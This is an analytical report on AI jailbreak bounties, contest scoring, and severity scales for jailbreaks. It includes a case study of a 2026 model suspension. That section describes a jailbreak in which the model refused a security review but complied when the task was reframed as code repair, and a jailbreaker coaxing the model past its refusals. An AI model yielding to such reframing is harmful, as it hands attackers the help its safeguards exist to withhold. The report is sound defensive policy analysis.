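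Exclusions can also deter finders from reporting bugs that might have qualified. Two interviewees said they sometimes held back a potential bug because they did not want to argue about scope. Finders could also hold back a jailbreak that gives both biological and chemical information, since Anthropic's main programme covers only the biological part.

Developers also exclude findings that they cannot reproduce reliably. When Anthropic announced its first universal-jailbreak bounty, Axios gave the example that a model revealing credit card information once, in a way nobody could repeat, would not qualify. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time. Such rules spare staff from investigating flukes, but they also give finders little reason to document a technique that works once in a hundred tries. That technique may still be serious, because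 an attacker with a script can make thousands of attempts.

### What contests reward instead

Competition organisers can reward repeated uses of the same weakness, which a single company's bounty usually ignores. Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest rewarded the total number of successful attacks, so an entrant who had found one weakness could gain by using it on task after task. Under Anthropic's security rules, the same weakness would earn one bounty. Counting every success shows how widely a weakness applies, but engineers get a shorter list of things to fix when each cause is paid for only once.

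Points for breaking many models encourage people to find attacks that transfer between developers. This is valuable because a shared weakness puts more users at risk, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not advertise extra payment for such attacks. Points for speed favour people who arrive with ready-made techniques. They discourage the slow work that produced the winning entries in Anthropic's public challenge. A prize for the first person to break each model partly corrects this, because it gives skilled entrants a reason to work on the hardest models after the easy ones have been broken.

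Scoring rules also affect what researchers can learn from the results. HackAPrompt deducted points for long prompts, so entrants had a reason to shorten attacks that already worked. Someone misusing a model has no such reason, so the submitted prompts are good evidence of how short an attack can be, but not of what attacks look like in practice.

### What higher payments change

A universal jailbreak pays a finder less than the most serious software flaws. Anthropic's security rules list an amount only for minor matters. The company may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a risk or for a flaw that someone else fixes. Its maximum of $35,000 for a jailbreak is close to the $30,000 or more that GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, pays its most trusted researchers for a critical bug. OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, about half the maximum that Google set for software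 flaws in 2024. Maximum rewards are a poor guide to earnings because few people receive them and the two kinds of work need different skills, but someone who could do either has a reason to choose security.

The best evidence of how finders respond to reward size comes from Google's bug bounties. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems (Tier 0) from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) counts 957 distinct bugs from January 2023 to December 2024 and compares the trend with two Google programmes whose rewards did not change.

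They measured the response as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means that twice the average payment goes with twice as many bugs.

| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09–0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 (0.08–0.58) |
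| Exceptional report quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 (0.36–5.39) |
| Tier 0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.24 (2.20–32.44) |

The Tier 0 result is striking but based on very few bugs. The published averages and shares imply about six in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after. Wang and colleagues could not show that the higher rewards caused the increase in bugs overall. Their evidence for Tier 0 was stronger, though an unrelated event at the same time could have contributed. All the researchers were affiliated with Google, so an independent replication would be useful.

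Some of the effort came from elsewhere in the programme. The share of bugs in Tier 2 fell by 52%, and the published figures imply that their number also fell, from about ten a month to seven. The number of newcomers barely changed, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Existing participants also found more of the most valuable bugs, which suggests that they could have found them earlier but had not thought it worth the effort.

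If jailbreak finders respond the same way, higher rewards for universal jailbreaks should attract more skilled work on them, some of it diverted from other findings. Anthropic's own results cannot isolate the effect of reward size, because the company changed other things when it raised its maximum reward.

Earlier research is consistent with finders responding to reward size, but gives weaker evidence of causation. Sridhar and Ng built an economic model of bounties from HackerOne data in 2021, and Wang and colleagues count their study among the observational ones that could not establish causation well. Zhao, Grossklags and Liu found in 2015 that higher rewards were associated with more reports, though reports to many organisations were still declining.

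Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, compared the bounties for two web browsers over three years. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 bugs in Chrome, an average of about $1,160, but a single bug could earn much more. Mozilla paid a fixed $3,000 each for 190 bugs in Firefox, about $570,000 in total. The chance of a large reward may therefore attract more work than a higher average payment. However, two browsers are a very small sample, and they differed in design as well as payout rules. In both programmes, most people who earned a reward earned only one, so the organisers of a jailbreak bounty should probably not count on a stable group of full-time finders.

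### Why reports dry up

Google raised payouts to revive its Chrome bounty after outside reports dropped significantly, which it took as a sign that bugs were becoming harder to find (Chromium Blog, 2012). It added a bonus of at least $1,000 for "particularly exploitable" bugs and required the finder to demonstrate the danger.

Such a drop may also occur because finders have moved to other programmes. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, analysed 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a launch and then declined. As a researcher found more bugs in one programme, the chance of finding another fell faster than the rewards rose, so switching programmes made financial sense. In the simplest of their statistical models, each new programme that opened in a month was associated with about 1.2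 fewer reports to each existing one.

A standing jailbreak bounty could stop receiving reports for the same reason, so a few months without a winning report are weak evidence that the safeguards have improved. A new model, classifier or set of questions might bring people back, much as a launch does. Maillart and colleagues also found that a programme with twice as many researchers typically had slightly more than twice as many bugs, which they explain by differences in skill and outlook. Vetting makes sense for a biology bounty, but it means fewer different people try.

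In a survey by Akgul and colleagues, money was the most important of several benefits of bug hunting, learning came second, and reputation was second from last. Under their statistical model, a hunter would rate money above reputation about 80% of the time. The respondents were software bug hunters who volunteered for the survey, and contest entrants may care more about rank.

Confidential jailbreak bounties give newcomers less to learn from. Eighteen of the 24 interviewees said they learned by reading other people's published bug reports. Hunters did not much mind whether a particular programme allowed publication, but they valued access to published reports in general. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their participants a comparable collection of past jailbreaks, so newcomers have to learn elsewhere.

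### From payment to repair

A report that earns a bounty has already passed several checks a company makes before fixing a problem. The finder has supplied the steps to reproduce the problem, since a vague report earns nothing. Staff have confirmed the problem, compared it with earlier reports and judged how serious it is. At Google, reviewers then pass it to the team responsible for the product. Wang and colleagues note that engineers often find exceptionally good reports easier to turn into changes.

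An unpaid jailbreak report may contain the same information as a paid one, but the finder has less reason to spend hours preparing it, and the company doesn't have to decide whether to pay. Anthropic asks people who email a jailbreak to include enough detail for staff to replicate it. If they don't, someone at the company has to work out the missing details before staff can weigh the report against others that need an engineer's time. Some finders never write up what they found because they know nobody will pay for it.

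Developers use reported jailbreaks to retrain their classifiers, so paying mainly for biological jailbreaks gives them more and better training examples in biology. Their defences against other harms may therefore improve more slowly, even if nobody has decided that those harms matter less.

A company's plans for fixing a problem can also determine which reports it pays for. In its May 2026 security rules, Anthropic said it was working on a general fix for ways to bypass the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming tool. It still welcomed reports of these bypasses but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the planned fix covered them. This saves money on a known problem but discourages people from looking for cases the fix might miss.

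No developer appears to have published repair times for paid and unpaid jailbreak reports, so the size of the effect is unknown. Factors other than payment can also draw attention to a jailbreak. The one that Amazon researchers found became urgent for Anthropic when the US government acted on it.

### The case for narrow rules

A bounty that pays for too much can use up reviewers' limited time. Wang and colleagues report that most submissions to Google's programmes lead to no product bug, and that an influx of poor reports written with AI tools in 2025 at times put critical strain on reviewers. Anthropic's security bounty now requires a working proof of concept with every submission, and its staff may close theoretical or false reports written by AI. GitHub's new rules go further in favouring quality. A researcher can qualify for its higher rates with one critical finding or two serious ones,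 but needs seven if they are all minor.

Paying for every narrow jailbreak would be expensive as well as slow. At $100 each, the 62,000 successful attacks in Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest would have cost $6.2 million, about 36 times the prize pool. Many of those attacks relied on the same few weaknesses, so most of the money would have gone to duplicate findings.

Concentrating on universal biological jailbreaks makes sense if a single success could contribute to mass casualties. Wang and colleagues suggest that even the loss of medium-value bugs after Google raised its rewards may have been an improvement, because those bugs also take time to assess. Mozilla normally pays only for browser flaws it rates as high or critical.

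These are good reasons to limit what a company pays for, but weaker reasons to limit what it examines. A developer that reads only reports within its bounty's scope cannot tell whether that scope is right. It could check by having staff investigate a random sample of unpaid jailbreak reports each month, including some on subjects the bounty excludes. If the samples kept turning up serious findings, it would have grounds to widen the bounty.

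## The Claude Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

In June 2026, a jailbreak report from Amazon researchers led the US Commerce Department to impose export controls on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for nearly three weeks. The researchers had found a way to make the model do security work that its classifiers should have blocked, a narrow jailbreak of a kind that bounties rarely pay for. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the US had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

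### Testing before the launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, while Fable 5 was open to the public. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

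Before the launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the model and found no universal jailbreak, according to a company statement that ITPro quoted. Outside red-teaming organisations found none either. A thousand hours without one is only modest evidence of strength, because participants in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 spent about 3,700 hours on a less ambitious system and found the one universal jailbreak in the last two days. Anthropic announced only the result for universal jailbreaks, so outsiders can't tell how many narrow ones the bounty participants found, or whether any resembled Amazon's.

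The UK's AI Security Institute made more progress in less time. On launch day Xander Davies, who leads its red team, posted that his colleagues had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), they got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, they could sometimes get the model to use tools to carry out several steps of a malicious task.

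Fable 5 still seems to have been harder to break than its main rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The same institute had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

### Pliny's claim

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that he claimed to have used several AI agents to write prompts that obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and what he said were the model's internal instructions.

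Anthropic replied that Pliny had not jailbroken its safety systems. He had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but he had not disabled the classifiers, which run separately. The company said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers in the screenshots. Opus 4.8, which takes over when the classifiers block a request, may have written them. The other answers contained only general information that was already public, and a wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

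The distinction between refusals and classifiers matters because Anthropic relies on the classifiers for the most serious risks. But refusal training is also a safeguard, so getting past it is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, though perhaps a harmless one. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and not every observer accepted its view of the model's defences. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, stated that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

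### How the Amazon report reached the government

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of what Amazon did, based mostly on unnamed sources in the government and close to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the exact time of the order.

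| Date and US Eastern time | Event | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon calls administration officials and shares its report | Axios |
| Thursday evening and Friday morning | At least five other companies also call officials | Axios |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model | An official, to Axios |
| Friday, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
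| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | The export-control order arrives | Anthropic |
| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide | Anthropic |

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, personally called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials to give the warning, according to SiliconANGLE's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Bessent, the national cyber director and the White House chief of staff then held an emergency meeting, according to Digital Today's summary of a Politico report. Amazon has not confirmed any of this. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details.

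It is also unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. Nolan noted that, according to one of Politico's sources, the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If so, Amazon was partly responding to that request, and not simply choosing to report to the government instead of the developer.

The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

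The two sides disagree about what happened that Friday. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Anthropic's source said the government mentioned a "national security threat" at 1 p.m. but gave no details. Both accounts could be true if they describe different calls. Amodei had argued in several conversations that the bypass was narrow, so by then he evidently knew roughly what the complaint was, even if the government had not set out its evidence.

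### Which finding led to the order

Some accounts attribute the suspension to the wrong jailbreak. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) wrote that Pliny's viral post had put the model "on a regulator's desk". Hall, writing for 0DIN, a company that runs a bounty programme for AI flaws, cited no evidence for the connection. SiliconANGLE's early report linked the order to the British institute's work but acknowledged that the Wall Street Journal pointed to Amazon.

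The evidence that Amazon's warning prompted the order is much stronger. The Wall Street Journal, Politico and Axios all traced the order to that warning, mostly citing people in or near the government. Sacks said the jailbreak came from a highly credible partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted, which is unlikely to describe a pseudonymous hacker. On the day of the order, Anthropic described the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. This matches the Amazon report and has little in common with Pliny's claims about chemistry and explosives. On 30 June, Anthropic said Amazon's report had prompted the order.

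No official is reported to have cited Pliny. Officials may still have seen the public posts, and nobody has published what the other five companies told them.

### How serious the finding was

Katie Moussouris was the only outside expert known to have read the report at the time. She created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon and now runs Luta Security. She described the report in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

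A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to learn where the flaws are. Moussouris argued that this behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence, because defenders need models that find, fix and test in this way. She also denied that it was a bypass. That goes too far, because Fable 5 refused the direct request and then did much of the same work when the request was described differently. Anthropic calls it a bypass, though a borderline one.

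Anthropic tested weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, and the company named eight of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

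This is good evidence that the answers in the report would not have helped an attacker much, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have done elsewhere. The researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves. Mythos is dangerous because it can find flaws that other models miss, and a test on easy flaws cannot show whether the same request would have unlocked that ability on harder code. Anthropic has not published a test on harder code.

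The government seems to have worried about that possibility. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. On that view, showing that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws did not address the concern, because GPT-5.5 had no stronger abilities behind its safeguards that a jailbreak could unlock.

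Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, which would have made speed far more important. Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Anthropic had strong reasons to play the finding down. Its most powerful public model was offline, and it had filed for a stock-market listing days earlier. It also chose Moussouris as the reviewer and gave her the report. She has the expertise to judge it and serves on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, but the administration did not regard her as neutral. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) relays an unnamed source's claim to Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have helped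 prompt the order.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that several other models, some of them open-weight, could review code similarly. Moussouris acknowledged that the other signatories had not read the Amazon report, so the letter supports the point about other models but not her reading of the research.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would be a more persuasive judge, since it belongs to the department that issued the order. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole, so it does not settle how dangerous this one jailbreak was. Four days before the government lifted the controls, CNAS still described the jailbreak's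 severity as contested and pointed out that the government had no standing process for receiving a jailbreak report, reproducing it and testing it on other models.

### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in the report. Anthropic says Amazon's technique still gets through in fewer than 1% of cases, and that in those cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It did not say how many more harmless coding requests the classifier blocks.

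Moussouris was therefore partly right. Anthropic could block the technique, but only by making the model less useful to the people she was worried about. In July, Anthropic published its categories of cybersecurity use. It classed repairing simple or already identified flaws as benign, which the classifiers should allow, and finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk. Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained seems to belong in those two categories.

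The security gain is also hard to see in the cases Amazon tested. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. An attacker with that code might therefore get much the same help as before. The classifier is more valuable if the technique would also have worked on harder problems that Fable 5 could solve but Opus 4.8 cannot. Anthropic's arguments that the finding was minor and that the fix was worthwhile therefore weaken each other, although satisfying the government was reason enough to build the classifier.

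### A report outside the bounty's terms

Amazon's finding was narrow and concerned cybersecurity, so it would not have qualified for Anthropic's standing bounty, which pays for universal jailbreaks in biology. Anthropic had accepted unpaid jailbreak reports by email, and ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* noted that Amazon had reportedly shared its findings with Anthropic first. But the report became important only when Jassy took it to the government. Pliny's post reached a large audience and led to a rebuttal. The British institute's result looks more serious than Amazon's from its description, but no official is known to have acted on it.

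A larger payment would hardly have changed Amazon's behaviour, because a company that has invested heavily in Anthropic does not need $35,000 and could reach Anthropic's executives without a bounty platform. Confidentiality might have mattered more. The published summary of Anthropic's bounty terms mentions no exception for governments, so a participant with the same finding could have been unsure whether they were allowed to tell officials.

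After the episode, Anthropic opened its unpaid channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks, started work on a severity scale, and promised to notify the government when someone identifies a significant jailbreak. A finder who reports privately to Anthropic can therefore no longer assume that only the company will know about the report.

One case is not enough to conclude that governments will usually react like this. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, which followed a dispute about military use of its models. Sacks denied that this had any influence, but nobody can know how officials would have treated the same report about another developer. The case also doesn't show whether a bounty for narrow cybersecurity jailbreaks would have revealed the problem sooner.

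The most important missing fact for judging private reporting is when Amazon told Anthropic. Kahn found this unclear, and Anthropic's timeline gives no date. If the researchers began testing only after the launch, Anthropic had at most two days before Jassy's call. Even by its own 2025 estimate, Anthropic needed at least a day to adjust its classifiers to a new jailbreak, so it could meet a 90-minute deadline only by taking the models down.

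## Severity ratings for jailbreaks

When Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline, they had no shared scale for how dangerous it was. Software security has used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10, for nearly two decades. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft an equivalent for jailbreaks, and it published an early version within days.

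Developers cannot block every jailbreak, so they need a ranking to decide which ones to deal with first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter post by a security practitioner, cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt.

### How Anthropic's draft works

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale applies only to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A rater scores each technique on four axes.

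| Axis | What the rater assesses | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No further than those tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
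| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain measures how much the jailbreak reduces the hacking knowledge an attacker needs. If the model produces ten possible exploits and only an expert can tell which of them works, the score falls. Ease of weaponization measures how little skill with language models the attacker needs, and the rater assumes that the attacker already knows the technique. A jailbreak that takes a skilled prompter dozens of retries could therefore score low on ease and still get the maximum of 4 for capability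 gain.

The rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) reports Anthropic's examples for both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A demonstration of SQL injection, an old method of inserting commands into a website's database, is rated CJS-0 if it comes from common tutorials.

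Staff may raise the calculated severity level but never lower it. They may raise it if they think the total understates the danger, for instance because no fix is likely soon, the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another open finding, or a single output is severe enough to need a response by itself. The ban on lowering the level stops a developer from scoring an embarrassing finding honestly and then marking it down. But the developer also chooses the four scores, and can get the same result by scoring capability gain too low.

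Anthropic wants raters to consider whether a jailbreak helps experts as well as novices, but in its biology bounties it worries most about non-experts. The difference makes some sense, because novice hackers can already download attack tools. Still, a jailbreak that let thousands of novices carry out ordinary attacks could do more total damage than one that sped up a few experts. In Mitchell's account of the draft, a technique can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack requires, which would cover at least some such jailbreaks.

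### The same output in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical case in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on a vast number of servers.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw in December 2021, so the capability gain is large. The breadth score depends on the technique. A technique that reveals only this flaw scores 0 for breadth, but staff could still raise the severity level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as one reason to do so.

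Jailbreaking a present-day model to get the same output adds no capability, because every scanner can already detect Log4Shell. The rater stops there and rates the finding CJS-0.

This is reasonable as a measure of how much the output helps an attacker, who could run a scanner instead. Anthropic applies the same logic to Fable 5's classifiers. It wants them to block only the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss.

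A rater may score the example instead of the technique. A careful researcher has good reason to demonstrate a jailbreak on a known flaw, because finding a new one in live software would be dangerous. If the same technique would also make the model find unknown flaws, a rating of zero is far too low. The Amazon report, which involved only flaws that weaker models could also find, would probably have scored CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence. Officials who feared what else the technique might unlock would have given it a much higher score for capability gain. The scale would have shown where the two sides disagreed without resolving the disagreement. Anthropic could require a test on harder code before anyone records a zero.

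### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, a draft that it advises people not to rely on yet. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3.

| Group | Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | About as capable in cyberattacks as a model without safeguards |
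| Severity | Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack |
| Likelihood | Ease of deployment | Needs continual steering by a highly knowledgeable person | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Likelihood | Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending on computation, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

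The rater adds the severity and likelihood scores to get a final rating between low and critical. The design is very close to Anthropic's. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all helped found the Forum and had worked together on the earlier draft, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether Anthropic contributed to the new one.

In the Forum's draft, however, capability gain is both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A small gain should therefore hold down the rating of a jailbreak that scores highly on everything else, whereas in Anthropic's draft only a gain of zero overrides the sum. The Forum also warns that a jailbreak scoring zero can still be harmful, and says the developer should handle it through ordinary platform policies and standard security ratings.

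The Forum also redefines the top score for capability gain. Anthropic's highest score requires output that would help an expert, while the Forum's compares the jailbroken model with one without safeguards. The two definitions give much the same result for a powerful model. But a small model could lose all its safeguards and still do nothing that free tools cannot, so it would fit the descriptions of both 0 and 3. The Forum presumably intends the score to be 0 in this case, but it could use the comment period to make this explicit.

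A jailbreak can get full marks for scope more easily than for Anthropic's breadth, because it only has to work in two unrelated categories. A technique that works only for writing malware and finding vulnerabilities could get the same scope score as one that defeats every cyber safeguard. Anthropic's biology bounties set a much higher bar for calling a jailbreak universal.

### What publication does to a rating

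When a finder publishes a jailbreak they had reported privately, only its discoverability score changes. Capability gain and breadth stay the same because the model's output and the other tools available to attackers haven't changed. Ease of weaponization also stays the same because Anthropic scores it on the assumption that the attacker already has the technique. If discoverability was 0, it rises to the maximum, and the severity level goes up if the new total reaches the next band.

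Assume, for illustration, that the Forum divides its 12 possible points into four equal bands (1–3 is low, 4–6 medium, 7–9 high and 10–12 critical) and that the ceiling set by capability gain does not apply.

| Jailbreak | Gain, scope and deployment | Discovery score, before and after | Total, before and after | Rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, hard to find | 2 + 2 + 2 | 0, then 3 | 6, then 9 | Medium, then high |
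| Serious, hard to find | 3 + 3 + 3 | 0, then 3 | 9, then 12 | High, then critical |
| Moderate, fairly easy to find | 2 + 2 + 2 | 2, then 3 | 8, then 9 | High both times |

With these bands, publishing a technique that scored 0 for discovery always raises its rating by one level. With wider bands, the rating would sometimes stay the same. Publication makes little difference for a jailbreak that is easy to find, because the rater has already assumed that attackers could find it.

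The last row might get a different score on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic gives the full score to a technique that is easy enough to find, but confidentiality can lower the score to zero if the finder is a trusted reporter. A jailbreak that such a reporter found in ten minutes and kept quiet about qualifies for both scores. A rater who gives it zero treats one person's silence as protection against everyone else who might find it. Scoring it this way also lets a developer lower the rating by having the finder sign an NDA. The Forum's discovery score seems to depend on how hard the technique is to find, with no credit for confidentiality. That rule is better because the easy jailbreak keeps its score of 2 no matter who knows about it.

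### Whether finders gain by publishing

A severity rating matters to finders if it affects something they want, such as a faster response. Anthropic says it will match its response to a jailbreak's severity. For the worst class of jailbreak, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the rating, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. A finder whose medium-rated report is waiting in a queue could therefore get faster action by publishing it.

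A public jailbreak is more dangerous than an unpublished one and ought to get faster action, because many people can use it at once, and some will. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, testers ran the same attacks on four leading models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks of the two weakest and none of the two strongest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, one of whom worked on the research, note that the attacks combined simple techniques that were already public. A developer that gave public techniques no extra priority would be ignoring the attacks that its users' adversaries are most likely to try.

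Discoverability should count toward the score used to prioritize staff's work today, but not the score used to set a finder's reward.

At Anthropic, that second score doesn't yet exist for cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can report them through the company's HackerOne channel, but reports are unpaid, so for now a higher CJS level can bring a quicker fix but no money. The channel is easy to confuse with Anthropic's two paid bounties on the same platform. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")*, a post by the Spanish security researcher Chema Alonso, calls the new channel a bug bounty and presents the CJS scale as the way to rate reports. Alonso gives no amounts, and neither of Anthropic's announcements mentions a reward.

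If Anthropic or another developer started paying by level, it could remove the incentive to publish by paying for every jailbreak as if it were already public. The moderate, hard-to-find jailbreak in the table would then earn the "high" rate from the start. This would cost more than paying by the actual rating. The developer could also cancel the payment for anyone who published before the agreed date.

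Repair times are harder to equalise between private and public reports, since staff should still drop other work when a dangerous jailbreak starts to spread. But a developer could set a maximum repair time for each private report, based on the severity rating the jailbreak would get if it were public, and let the finder publish a general description if the developer missed the deadline. Someone with an unanswered report would then have an approved way to apply pressure, and less reason to post the working prompt.

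A developer could also pay by a score that has no term for publicity. 0DIN, which runs its own bounty for AI flaws, built one called the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* presents it, like the later scales, as an answer to CVSS. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects it can be adapted to + 0.30 × quality of the output)

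In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works in two of three subject areas and gives answers of 80% quality. It scores 6.95 out of 10, and would score the same if the finder posted it online. The formula is therefore a safer basis for payment but a poor guide to urgency. It also measures how many developers share the weakness, which the two newer scales apparently leave out. On the CJS scale, a technique that works on five companies' models gets no extra points for breadth, because Anthropic counts only the targets and tasks.

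### Lessons from software scoring

A Resilient Cyber post approves of Anthropic's four criteria as a start but warns against letting a severity score decide what gets fixed. CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The post cites an unnamed study that found prioritising by CVSS alone no better than choosing flaws at random. The post also reports that the US government's cybersecurity agency has replaced repair rules based on CVSS with a broader decision framework. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to the post, it achieves the same reduction in risk with an eighth of the repair work.

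Jailbreak ratings have the same gap. None of Anthropic's four axes measures whether people are already using a jailbreak to do harm, although the company's example of the most severe class was a jailbreak in active use against power grids or banks. Staff could raise the level in such a case, but that leaves it to their discretion whether to count the most urgent fact about a jailbreak. Nobody seems to have built an equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks, and outsiders would struggle to, because the evidence of misuse is mostly in the developers' logs.

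Ratings also don't account for where the model is deployed. A Resilient Cyber post notes that a jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot could be a disaster in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Resilient Cyber expects developers to leave it to the organisations using their models to adjust the ratings for this, and expects most of those organisations not to do it, as happened with CVSS.

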